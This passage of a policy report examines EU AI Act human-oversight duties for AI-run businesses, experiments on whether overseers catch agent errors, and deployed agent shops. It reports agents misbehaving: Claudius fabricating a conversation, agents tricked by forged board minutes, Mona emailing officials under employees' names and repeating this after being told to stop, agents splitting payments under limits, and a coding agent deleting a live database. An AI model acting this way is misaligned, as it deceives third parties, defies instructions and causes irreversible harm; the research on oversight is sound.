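Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before putting the system on the market or into service, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check this database. A market surveillance authority can later overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

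### General agents and teams of agents

So far the shop has had a separate agent for each activity. A real business might instead rent one general-purpose agent to run everything. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, placed agents mainly in that existing category in April 2026, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. This classification does not by itself require human oversight, because a general-purpose system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a high-risk use.

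The Service Desk likewise relies on the existing rules for systems and models. The European Commission adds there that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether it counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the laboratory that made it. Autonomy can therefore affect how the Commission classifies the model, but not how a provider classifies the shop agent built on it. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

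Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent sold as broadly useful is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service "is insufficient" on its own if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes those uses. Suppose a software company advertises an agent that "runs your whole shop, couriers included", but its terms forbid using the agent to manage workers. The Commission would treat the agent as high-risk, and the company would have to build it for human oversight.

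A more careful company would leave the couriers out of its adverts and repeat the exclusion in every manual and contract. Its agent would then not be high-risk, even though it might be technically identical to the other company's. This makes some sense in a product-safety law, where a maker is responsible for the uses it intends, but less sense for software that will attempt almost any office task a customer types in.

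In the draft, the European Commission would also treat several AI systems as one if they work together and jointly influence a decision about a person, so that providers cannot escape the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. It extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". If the shop's customer-service agent summarised complaints about couriers and the courier agent used the summaries to decide whom to drop, both agents could belong to one high-risk system.

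This could widen the Act's coverage considerably, since agents in an AI-run business constantly use each other's outputs. An overseer of the couriers might then also have some say over a pricing agent whose fees determined how many parcels each courier had to carry. But the draft leaves out functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Its passage on credit scoring also limits the compliance assessment of a system with several purposes to the high-risk purpose. If that principle applied generally, a single agent running the whole business would need human oversight for its dealings with couriers and its credit scores, but not for its buying.

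The drafting here is still rough. One paragraph denies the Article 6(3) exemptions to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the systems share a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it would deny an exemption to a simple interview scheduler because it belonged to a team of agents. The paragraph also cites an earlier paragraph about natural persons, apparently by mistake.

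The Commission may fix this in the final version of the guidelines, which it does not appear to have adopted as of early December 2026. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, more than three months after that date. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gave 23 June as the last day for comments, while Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) later gave 23 July. Jones Day expected the final text before the high-risk duties apply, now in December 2027. The Commission has moved faster on Article 50, publishing its final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July.

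### When the shop becomes a provider

Suppose the shop's director rents a general agent from the careful software company, which says in all its materials that the agent must not be used to manage workers. The director then tells the agent to manage the couriers, give the best ones the best routes and stop using the worst. The director is now using the agent for a high-risk purpose that its provider ruled out.

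Because this changes the agent's intended purpose, Article 25(1)(c), which expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, makes the shop its provider. The shop must meet the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It must write the technical documentation, assess the agent against the Act's requirements, and ensure that people can oversee the agent as Article 14 requires. A company with one director and no engineers could hardly do this for software that somebody else wrote.

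The Digital Omnibus spelled out the help that such a company can expect. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. This help would be very useful to the shop, but the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, as the software company did.

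Read with the draft guidelines, this means the cooperation duty rarely applies to general agents. If the provider has not consistently excluded high-risk uses, the agent was high-risk from the start, and the shop is only a deployer. If the provider has excluded them, the shop becomes the provider and has no right to the original provider's help. The duty applies mainly in cases between these two, such as when a company sells an agent only for planning warehouse space and does not mention other uses. Exempting a provider that gave a clear warning is reasonable, but the duty to make the agent possible to oversee then falls on the business least able to carry it out.

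A director could object that typing an instruction does not modify an agent's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's materials, which the director has not changed, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose, so the director would only have misused the agent. But people normally change what a general-purpose system does by giving it instructions, so on this reading Article 25(1)(c) would rarely apply to the general-purpose systems it mentions. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

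The outcome is harder to predict when no human chooses the new use. The director might ask only for fewer late deliveries, and the agent might decide on its own to score couriers and drop the slowest. A regulator could still attribute the change to the company, since the company's agent made it. Or the agent might write a new courier-scoring program. The company would then be a provider without Article 25, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. Either way, agents could bring the company under the Act's heaviest duties in an afternoon, and the director might not find out until something went wrong.

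### The shop inside and outside the EU

The shop's activities are classified the same way in all three variants. The variants differ in whether the Act applies to the business and in who could carry out its duties.

The simplest variant is the EU company with one human director. Article 2 covers deployers established in the EU, so the company must assign an overseer for the courier and credit agents. The director could take on that job but is not required to.

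In the variant outside the EU, Article 2(1)(c) determines whether the Act applies. It extends the Act to deployers in non-EU countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of an American platform that uses AI to allocate tasks to workers in the EU, which may be directly subject to the Act. The shop's couriers are a similar case, since an instruction to take a parcel across Lyon is clearly output used in the EU.

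The credit agent is a slightly harder case. A shop in Singapore could claim that it uses each score there, where its computers decide whether to offer instalments. But the decision determines what a customer in Lyon can buy, and Faegre Drinker gives a similar example of a foreign company that uses AI to assess job candidates in the EU. If Article 2 excluded such cases, a lender could avoid the Act by moving its servers.

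The foreign shop could owe duties under Article 26 without having anyone in the EU to contact about them, because only providers, not deployers, have to appoint authorised representatives. Whether Article 2 covers the shop makes no difference to oversight of its stock, prices and supplier contracts, since no duty to appoint an overseer exists for those activities anywhere.

In the last variant, no human takes part in running the company from day to day. If the company is in the EU, or the output of its agents is used there, it has the same duties as the companies in the other variants. It must assign a competent human to oversee its courier and credit agents, but may run the rest of the business without human oversight. It is unclear how a company with no active human can be said to use an AI system.

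### Who the deployer is when nobody directs the business

Under Article 3(4), a person, company, public authority, agency or "other body" is a deployer if it is "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. An AI agent is almost certainly not a deployer. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", and "other body" seems to mean an organisation, since it follows public authorities and agencies in the list. When the shop's main agent rents a second agent to write adverts, the deployer of both must therefore be a person or organisation.

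In an ordinary firm, the meaning of "authority" is clear because the company has the legal power to decide how to use the system and its managers use that power. In a shop without active humans, only the legal power remains. The company holds the account with the software provider, pays the bills and could lawfully cancel the service, but no person makes these decisions.

If "authority" in the Act's definition of a deployer means legal power, a company with no human managers is still the deployer. If it means that somebody actually directs the system, there may be no deployer, and the duties in Article 26 would apply to no one. The first reading is much better, because the definition includes companies, which always act through others, and because the second reading would let a business shed its legal duties by dismissing its last manager. But the first reading also has an awkward result,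 since the company must assign a human overseer and only its AI agents are available to do so.

Suppose a person tells an agent to set up an online shop and make money, then ignores it. At first that person is the deployer, because they hold the account and can close it, and running a shop for profit is not a personal, non-professional activity. Ignoring the agent does not end their legal power over it. If the agent registers a company, assuming company law allows this, and moves the accounts into the company's name, the company probably becomes the deployer instead. The person may then be only a shareholder, and the Act places no duties on shareholders as such.

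The definition fails altogether if there is no company and no traceable person. An agent might keep trading after its owner has died or vanished, paying for its own computing from the shop's takings. An heir might have legal power over it, but until someone found that heir, an authority would have nobody to treat as the deployer. The firms that host the agent's software or process its payments would be poor substitutes. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft transparency guidelines, suggests that someone who passes on AI-generated content without authority over the system's use is probably not a deployer. A hosting firm that rents out a server and has no say in what the shop sells seems to be in a similar position.

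The provider would remain, and if it still runs the service, it might be able to switch the agent off. But the deployer's duties do not pass to the provider when the deployer is missing, and the provider has to design the agent for human oversight only if the agent is high-risk. If an abandoned shop buys and sells goods, sends them through a delivery company and gives no credit, the Act would not require anyone to oversee its agent, or require the agent to be built so that a person could oversee it.

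## Experiments on whether human overseers catch AI errors

For oversight under Articles 14 and 26 to work, whoever oversees the example shop's courier and credit agents must notice when one goes wrong. Researchers have tested whether recruiters, pathologists, programmers and members of the public catch AI errors, with mostly discouraging results.

### Recruiters and lenders advised by a discriminatory AI

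The test closest to the Act's high-risk uses comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In summer 2023, it recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to give back. Professionals could earn a few euros more by choosing applicants with better results.

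A group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI help, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

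The professionals often overrode the AI, however. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals overrode discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, so an inspector who took frequent overrides as proof of good oversight would have been misled.

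In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their past decisions had been right. Some doubted that an AI could grade interviews at all, so part of their resistance may have been specific to this set-up. In the Commission's own summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

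### What earlier research found, and what has changed

Psychologists worried about human supervision of machines long before modern AI. The 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need for it (summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, 2026). Research in aviation and similar settings later documented two kinds of automation bias. People overlooked problems that a machine failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

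*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

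Later studies support much of Green's conclusion, but they also suggest that results depend on who the overseer is. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's help. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases (similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies), bad AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

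*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or no stake in it. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced credit officer might therefore oversee the shop's credit agent better than Green's review suggests. But the Joint Research Centre tested professionals on a simplified version of their own work, and their experience did not make them resist the discriminatory AI.

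The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An overseer who can approve a decision with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it has an incentive to approve it.

### Approving an agent's requests

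Someone who oversees an AI agent usually sees a series of requests to act, and a request can look harmless even when it would cause harm in combination with earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

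They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the approval screen showed:

| What the overseer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
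| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better screens more than halved unsafe approvals, mostly by giving people more information. The benefit of arranging the same information differently could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the arranged version and the plain log.

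The results support one part of the Act's approach, requiring providers to design for oversight. If the example shop's software company offered only the short description, even a conscientious overseer might approve about half of the bad requests. But people took roughly twice as long per decision with the two fuller screens and found the work much more demanding.

Setting rules in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend, is one way to save time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simple version of this on 113 American adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

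One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the overreach. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model passed to them, and blocked 54%. A third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked 40%.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. However, the 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered, which gives some support to Baum and colleagues, who also rely on firm limits. The comparison between the groups is less reliable because Yan later added people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, and the analysis of approval rates was exploratory.

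All three groups reported similarly high levels of control, despite these differences in what they let through. The shop's director could likewise sincerely tell an inspector that everything was under control and be wrong.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Overseers can also let an agent finish and then inspect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

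Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. They readily spotted errors that made the checks fail. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the shop's courier overseer should know courier work, and general AI literacy training would be a poor substitute for that knowledge.

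Alertness may also fade quickly. When a hidden error came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they caught it in only one of 11. These samples are very small, but an overseer might likewise pass one of the "forced error" tests that AESIA suggests and be inattentive again soon afterwards. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of errors before seeing their results from the first three tasks and 51% afterwards, though practice could also explain some of the improvement.

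Clearer explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the users noticed.

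The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too little to mean much in such a small study. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the previous study, people had often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an older experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people also did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice.

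More information helped the volunteers who approved requests but barely helped the browser agent's users. A likely reason is that the volunteers could compare each request with a written instruction, such as "summary totals only", whereas the browser agent's users had to work out whether an answer was true. If so, the shop's overseer would be better at enforcing a €500 limit on payments to new suppliers than at judging whether the agent treats couriers fairly.

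People can avoid some of these problems by redoing the work themselves, but then the agent saves them little effort. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that marked students' tests began by marking all the tests themselves. People who supervise several agents at once risk thinking too little about the work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a display that let 16 people each run about three coding agents at a time, roughly one more than they managed without it. One participant who preferred the old display worried about "not thinking as hard" with the new one.

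### What short experiments cannot show

Overseeing a shop for a year would be very different from taking part in these experiments. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 20. Errors were also far more common than they would be in a working business. Half of the requests in one study were unsafe, and seven of the 18 actions in the other went too far. If the shop's agents made one mistake in 50 actions, an overseer could approve dozens of good requests in a row and might reasonably stop looking closely.

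The overseers also risked no fine, lawsuit or job loss, though the recruiters and lenders could lose a few euros. This seriously limits what we can conclude about an accountable-human mandate, whose supporters expect accountability to make people more careful. They may be right, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But overseers who fear punishment might also refuse too much, including good orders. These studies did not test whether personal penalties would have either effect.

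Most of the tasks also had a known right answer or a clear instruction that the agent had broken. An overseer watching for gradual drift in a business would have neither. Better agents should make fewer errors than the ones in these studies, but their overseers would get less practice at spotting errors.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective overseers need enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control means that they can decide what to do and follow through without, for example, being too tired or distracted. A person who only wants to get through the queue does not meet the requirement on intentions.

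The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). As the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises it, overseers must be able to override decisions and have the authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions". They need all the information necessary to evaluate a decision, which the system should explain through a clear interface. The EDPS also considers overseers' intentions and expertise.

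Article 14 contributes most to the overseer's causal power. However, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that it requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. Article 14 also partly secures the overseer's access to knowledge, but it does not specify an approval screen, and the rate of unsafe approvals was 31 percentage points higher with a poor screen than with a good one.

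The article does much less to support self-control. It calls for awareness of automation bias, but that may not be enough, because the professionals who used the discriminatory AI had a comparable warning and it did not help them. The training that Article 26 requires should help with expertise, but neither article limits overseers' workload or protects those whose employers dislike interruptions. The recruiters and lenders who would not challenge company guidelines had the power to override the AI but lacked a reason to put fairness above their employer's wishes.

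Deployers can address this themselves with several known remedies listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*: having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, leaving enough time to deliberate, and checking a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Each would make the shop's oversight slower and more expensive. In a follow-up checklist, the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses and asks for more formal and robust processes where the risk is high.

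### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

Suppose the example shop's agents take 2,000 actions a day and an overseer needs 30 seconds to review each one. Hossain and colleagues measured review times of 16 to 39 seconds, although Yan's participants spent only about eight seconds per action when they reviewed everything. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every action would take 16.7 hours, more than two eight-hour working days. If the overseers caught half of the errors in the actions they reviewed, the other half would still get through.

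The shop might instead review a random 5% of actions, which is 100 a day and takes 50 minutes. The overseer would then see 5% of the errors and spot half of those, so the shop would catch 2.5% of all errors.

Now suppose that 100 of the daily actions are large or hard to reverse, such as signing supplier contracts, making big payments and dropping couriers. These actions account for 80% of the loss that errors could cause, and errors are equally likely in every action. Reviewing only these 100 also takes 50 minutes and catches 2.5% of errors, but it prevents 40% of the potential loss, because the overseer spots 50% of the errors in actions that account for 80% of that loss.

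| Actions reviewed before they take effect | Number a day | Time | Errors caught | Potential loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | 50% | 50% |
| A random 5% | 100 | 50 minutes | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Only the large or irreversible ones | 100 | 50 minutes | 2.5% | 40% |
| The large or irreversible ones and a random 5% of the rest | 195 | 98 minutes | 4.9% | 40.5% |

The 80% figure is invented, and a shop with many small sales and few big contracts would gain less. A better approval screen could prevent more of the loss. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 76% of unsafe requests. If the shop's overseer did as well, reviewing the 100 large actions would take about 55 minutes and prevent 61% of the potential loss. The overseer would probably do worse, because errors are rarer in real work than in the study.

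Somebody also has to identify the large actions correctly. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences on a deliberately difficult set. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. If the shop's software missed the same share of large actions, the loss prevented would fall from 40% to about 34%. An agent could also split one payment of €2,000 into five of €400 and stay under a €500 threshold, even if nobody planned it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of approving agents' actions and concludes that only screening by risk could provide both high security and little fatigue, but no product in use has adopted it.

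The shop also can't work out how much to review from its agents' accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Reviewing only large actions also misses the small, reversible ones through which a business could drift. Suppose the courier agent starts lowering the scores of couriers who refuse night work, and this affects 200 of the 1,900 smaller actions each day. A random 5% sample of the smaller actions would include about ten examples, and an overseer who spotted half would see five. Reviewing the sample would prevent almost no loss, but it would give the overseer a chance of noticing the pattern within a day. However, a drop from 64 to 62 may look normal by itself. The overseer would probably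 find the problem sooner by comparing the scores of couriers who refuse night work with those of couriers who accept it, but only if they thought to make that comparison.

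## How human supervision has worked in deployed systems

A few companies have let AI agents run businesses with real customers while people watched. The agents usually lost money and needed more human help than the headlines suggested. People stopped several bad decisions, sometimes only because they happened to be reading the agents' messages.

### Anthropic's office shop

For about a month in early 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the work people still did. Claudius had instructions to email wholesalers, but its email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, secretly posed as the wholesaler and also stocked the shelves.

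A human therefore handled every order before any goods arrived. Andon Labs could have refused to supply the metal cubes but didn't, presumably to see what Claudius would do. Claudius then priced the cubes below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

Claudius's mistakes were easier to spot than to correct. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If the example shop's director only told an agent to treat couriers better, the agent might also agree and then carry on as before. A software limit on what the agent can do would be more reliable.

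In one episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Staff noticed at once, but Anthropic could not explain what had caused this or how the agent recovered. An overseer who has to monitor for anomalies under Article 14 could likewise notice one but be unable to tell whether it was safe to let the agent continue.

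Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a shop run with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, track its customers, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic still gave it no access to a payment interface, so that a human would have to approve every purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

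Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. However, it kept adjusting the set-up during the trial, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so the results cannot show how much each change helped.

A second AI agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the two agents running on the same model and therefore sharing many blind spots. A business that replaced its human overseer with another copy of the agent could have the same problem.

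Humans caught two legal problems that both agents might have missed. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague objected and added that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

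Anthropic does not describe either colleague as an assigned overseer. They worked at an AI company, could read the conversation and were amused enough to join in. The example shop's agents would negotiate with suppliers by private email, with no one else reading the messages.

### The newsroom that deposed an AI chief executive

The Wall Street Journal's trial ran for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The columnist Joanna Stern writes, in an account republished by To Vima, that she received the deliveries, stocked the machine and recorded its contents, while the agents handled ordering and prices. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel and began manipulating Claudius. One cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and all its prices fell to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

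After a week, Anthropic brought in a better model and Seymour Cash, a chief executive for the business, and order returned for a while. Then a reporter showed Claudius a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, in which the board suspended the chief executive's powers. Claudius passed this on, Seymour Cash eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

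Stern could read the two agents' private chat and had the goods in her possession, so she was better informed than most company directors would be. Andon Labs could end the trial and eventually did. Neither was trying to run a profitable shop, and Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses, so the losses are weak evidence of how well a determined overseer would have done.

The forged minutes raise a more general problem for a law requiring an accountable human. Such a law can give a director the power to overrule every agent in the business, but a customer with a convincing forged document has the same power if the agents can't tell the two people apart. The software would need to verify who was giving an order, and preferably let the director stop an agent without having to persuade it.

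### The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human staff in 2026. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

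In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

It is hard to say who made this decision. The people at Andon Labs noticed the problem, raised the question and had the final say, but asking an agent whether somebody is still a good fit already suggests an answer. The lab could also have stepped in months earlier. One worker told Pirate Wires that the AI manager was "a damn near non-entity", which suggests the staff had little supervision of any kind on most days.

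The Stockholm café is the closest real case to the EU version of the example shop. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the baristas. An agent called Mona advertises for staff, interviews and hires them, buys supplies and negotiates with customers. Daily Sabah reports that Mona also arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that an AI agent cannot legally hold a permit, so these presumably belong to Vectorview AB, which the café's website names as the operating company.

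Business has been poor. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), which draws on a visit to the café, reports that Mona's funds had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 by June, though much of the early spending went on one-off set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the AI model match or exceed the café's revenue.

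Mona's purchases included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, which cost the café money but did nobody else much harm. Its emails to the authorities were more serious. It wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After somebody told it to stop, it did the same thing again under another employee's name. It also sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen as part of its application for the seating permit, and the police sent it back.

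Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that officials and suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. He wants a human to check any outgoing action that affects other people. This would catch actions that a spending limit would miss, such as an email to a licensing office, which costs nothing. It would also require a lot of checking in a business like the example shop, where most actions affect a customer, courier or supplier.

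The café can call on an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby and looks after the till and the technical side, but Nextgov/FCW reports that she rarely comes in, because Mona is supposed to manage without her. Andon Labs is sceptical of human supervision in general. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet the lab keeps the workers' contracts in its own name and left the San Francisco dismissal to humans.

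### Would the AI Act have required an overseer?

None of these businesses had to comply with Articles 14 and 26, which do not apply until December 2027, and only the café is in the EU. The results below assume that the duties were in force and that all the businesses were in the EU.

| Business | Who could stop the agent | What they could see | High-risk activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Every purchase; chats with customers | Possibly the offer of a security job |
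| Wall Street Journal machine | Andon Labs | Deliveries and the agents' private chat, through Stern | None |
| San Francisco shop | Andon Labs, as leaseholder and employer | The agent's conversation logs | Hiring and dismissing staff |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs, as leaseholder and employer | Its finances, on a screen; other matters through staff and an occasional visitor | Hiring staff, and probably monitoring their work |

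Andon Labs would probably be both provider and deployer of Luna, because it built the agent on somebody else's model and uses it in its own shop. In Stockholm, the deployer might be the operating company. It might be able to name the employee who lives nearby as overseer, since Article 26 sets no minimum hours, but she would need the training and authority to override Mona's hiring decisions.

The overseer's duties would not cover the emails to the licensing office, because applying for an alcohol licence is not a high-risk use. The transparency duty in Article 50 might have helped, but it began only in August 2026, a few months after the emails. It would have required that the officials be told they were corresponding with a machine, but it would not have made anyone responsible for stopping the machine.

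Andon Labs could also argue that the café falls outside the Act, because Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the lab calls the café a controlled experiment. A regulator would have good reason to reject that argument, since the café also sells coffee to the public and employs people, and a separate exemption for testing before a product launch excludes tests in real-world conditions.

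Replacing an agent's model may or may not end the Act's exemption for older systems, but it can change how the agent treats staff. Within a few months, Andon Labs switched its agent Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5. A barista Mona had hired found that the manager, previously easy-going, now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered buns.

Other firms want to do this commercially. Y Combinator's *Light Anchor* describes a company with one main online consumer brand and several experimental stores, all run by AI agents. The company hopes to operate thousands of such businesses with "little to no human intervention". Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The platform's future users may be less willing than a research lab to guarantee wages or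 publish embarrassing mistakes.

### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

An overseer can also be willing to intervene but have no time to do so. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account soon afterwards.

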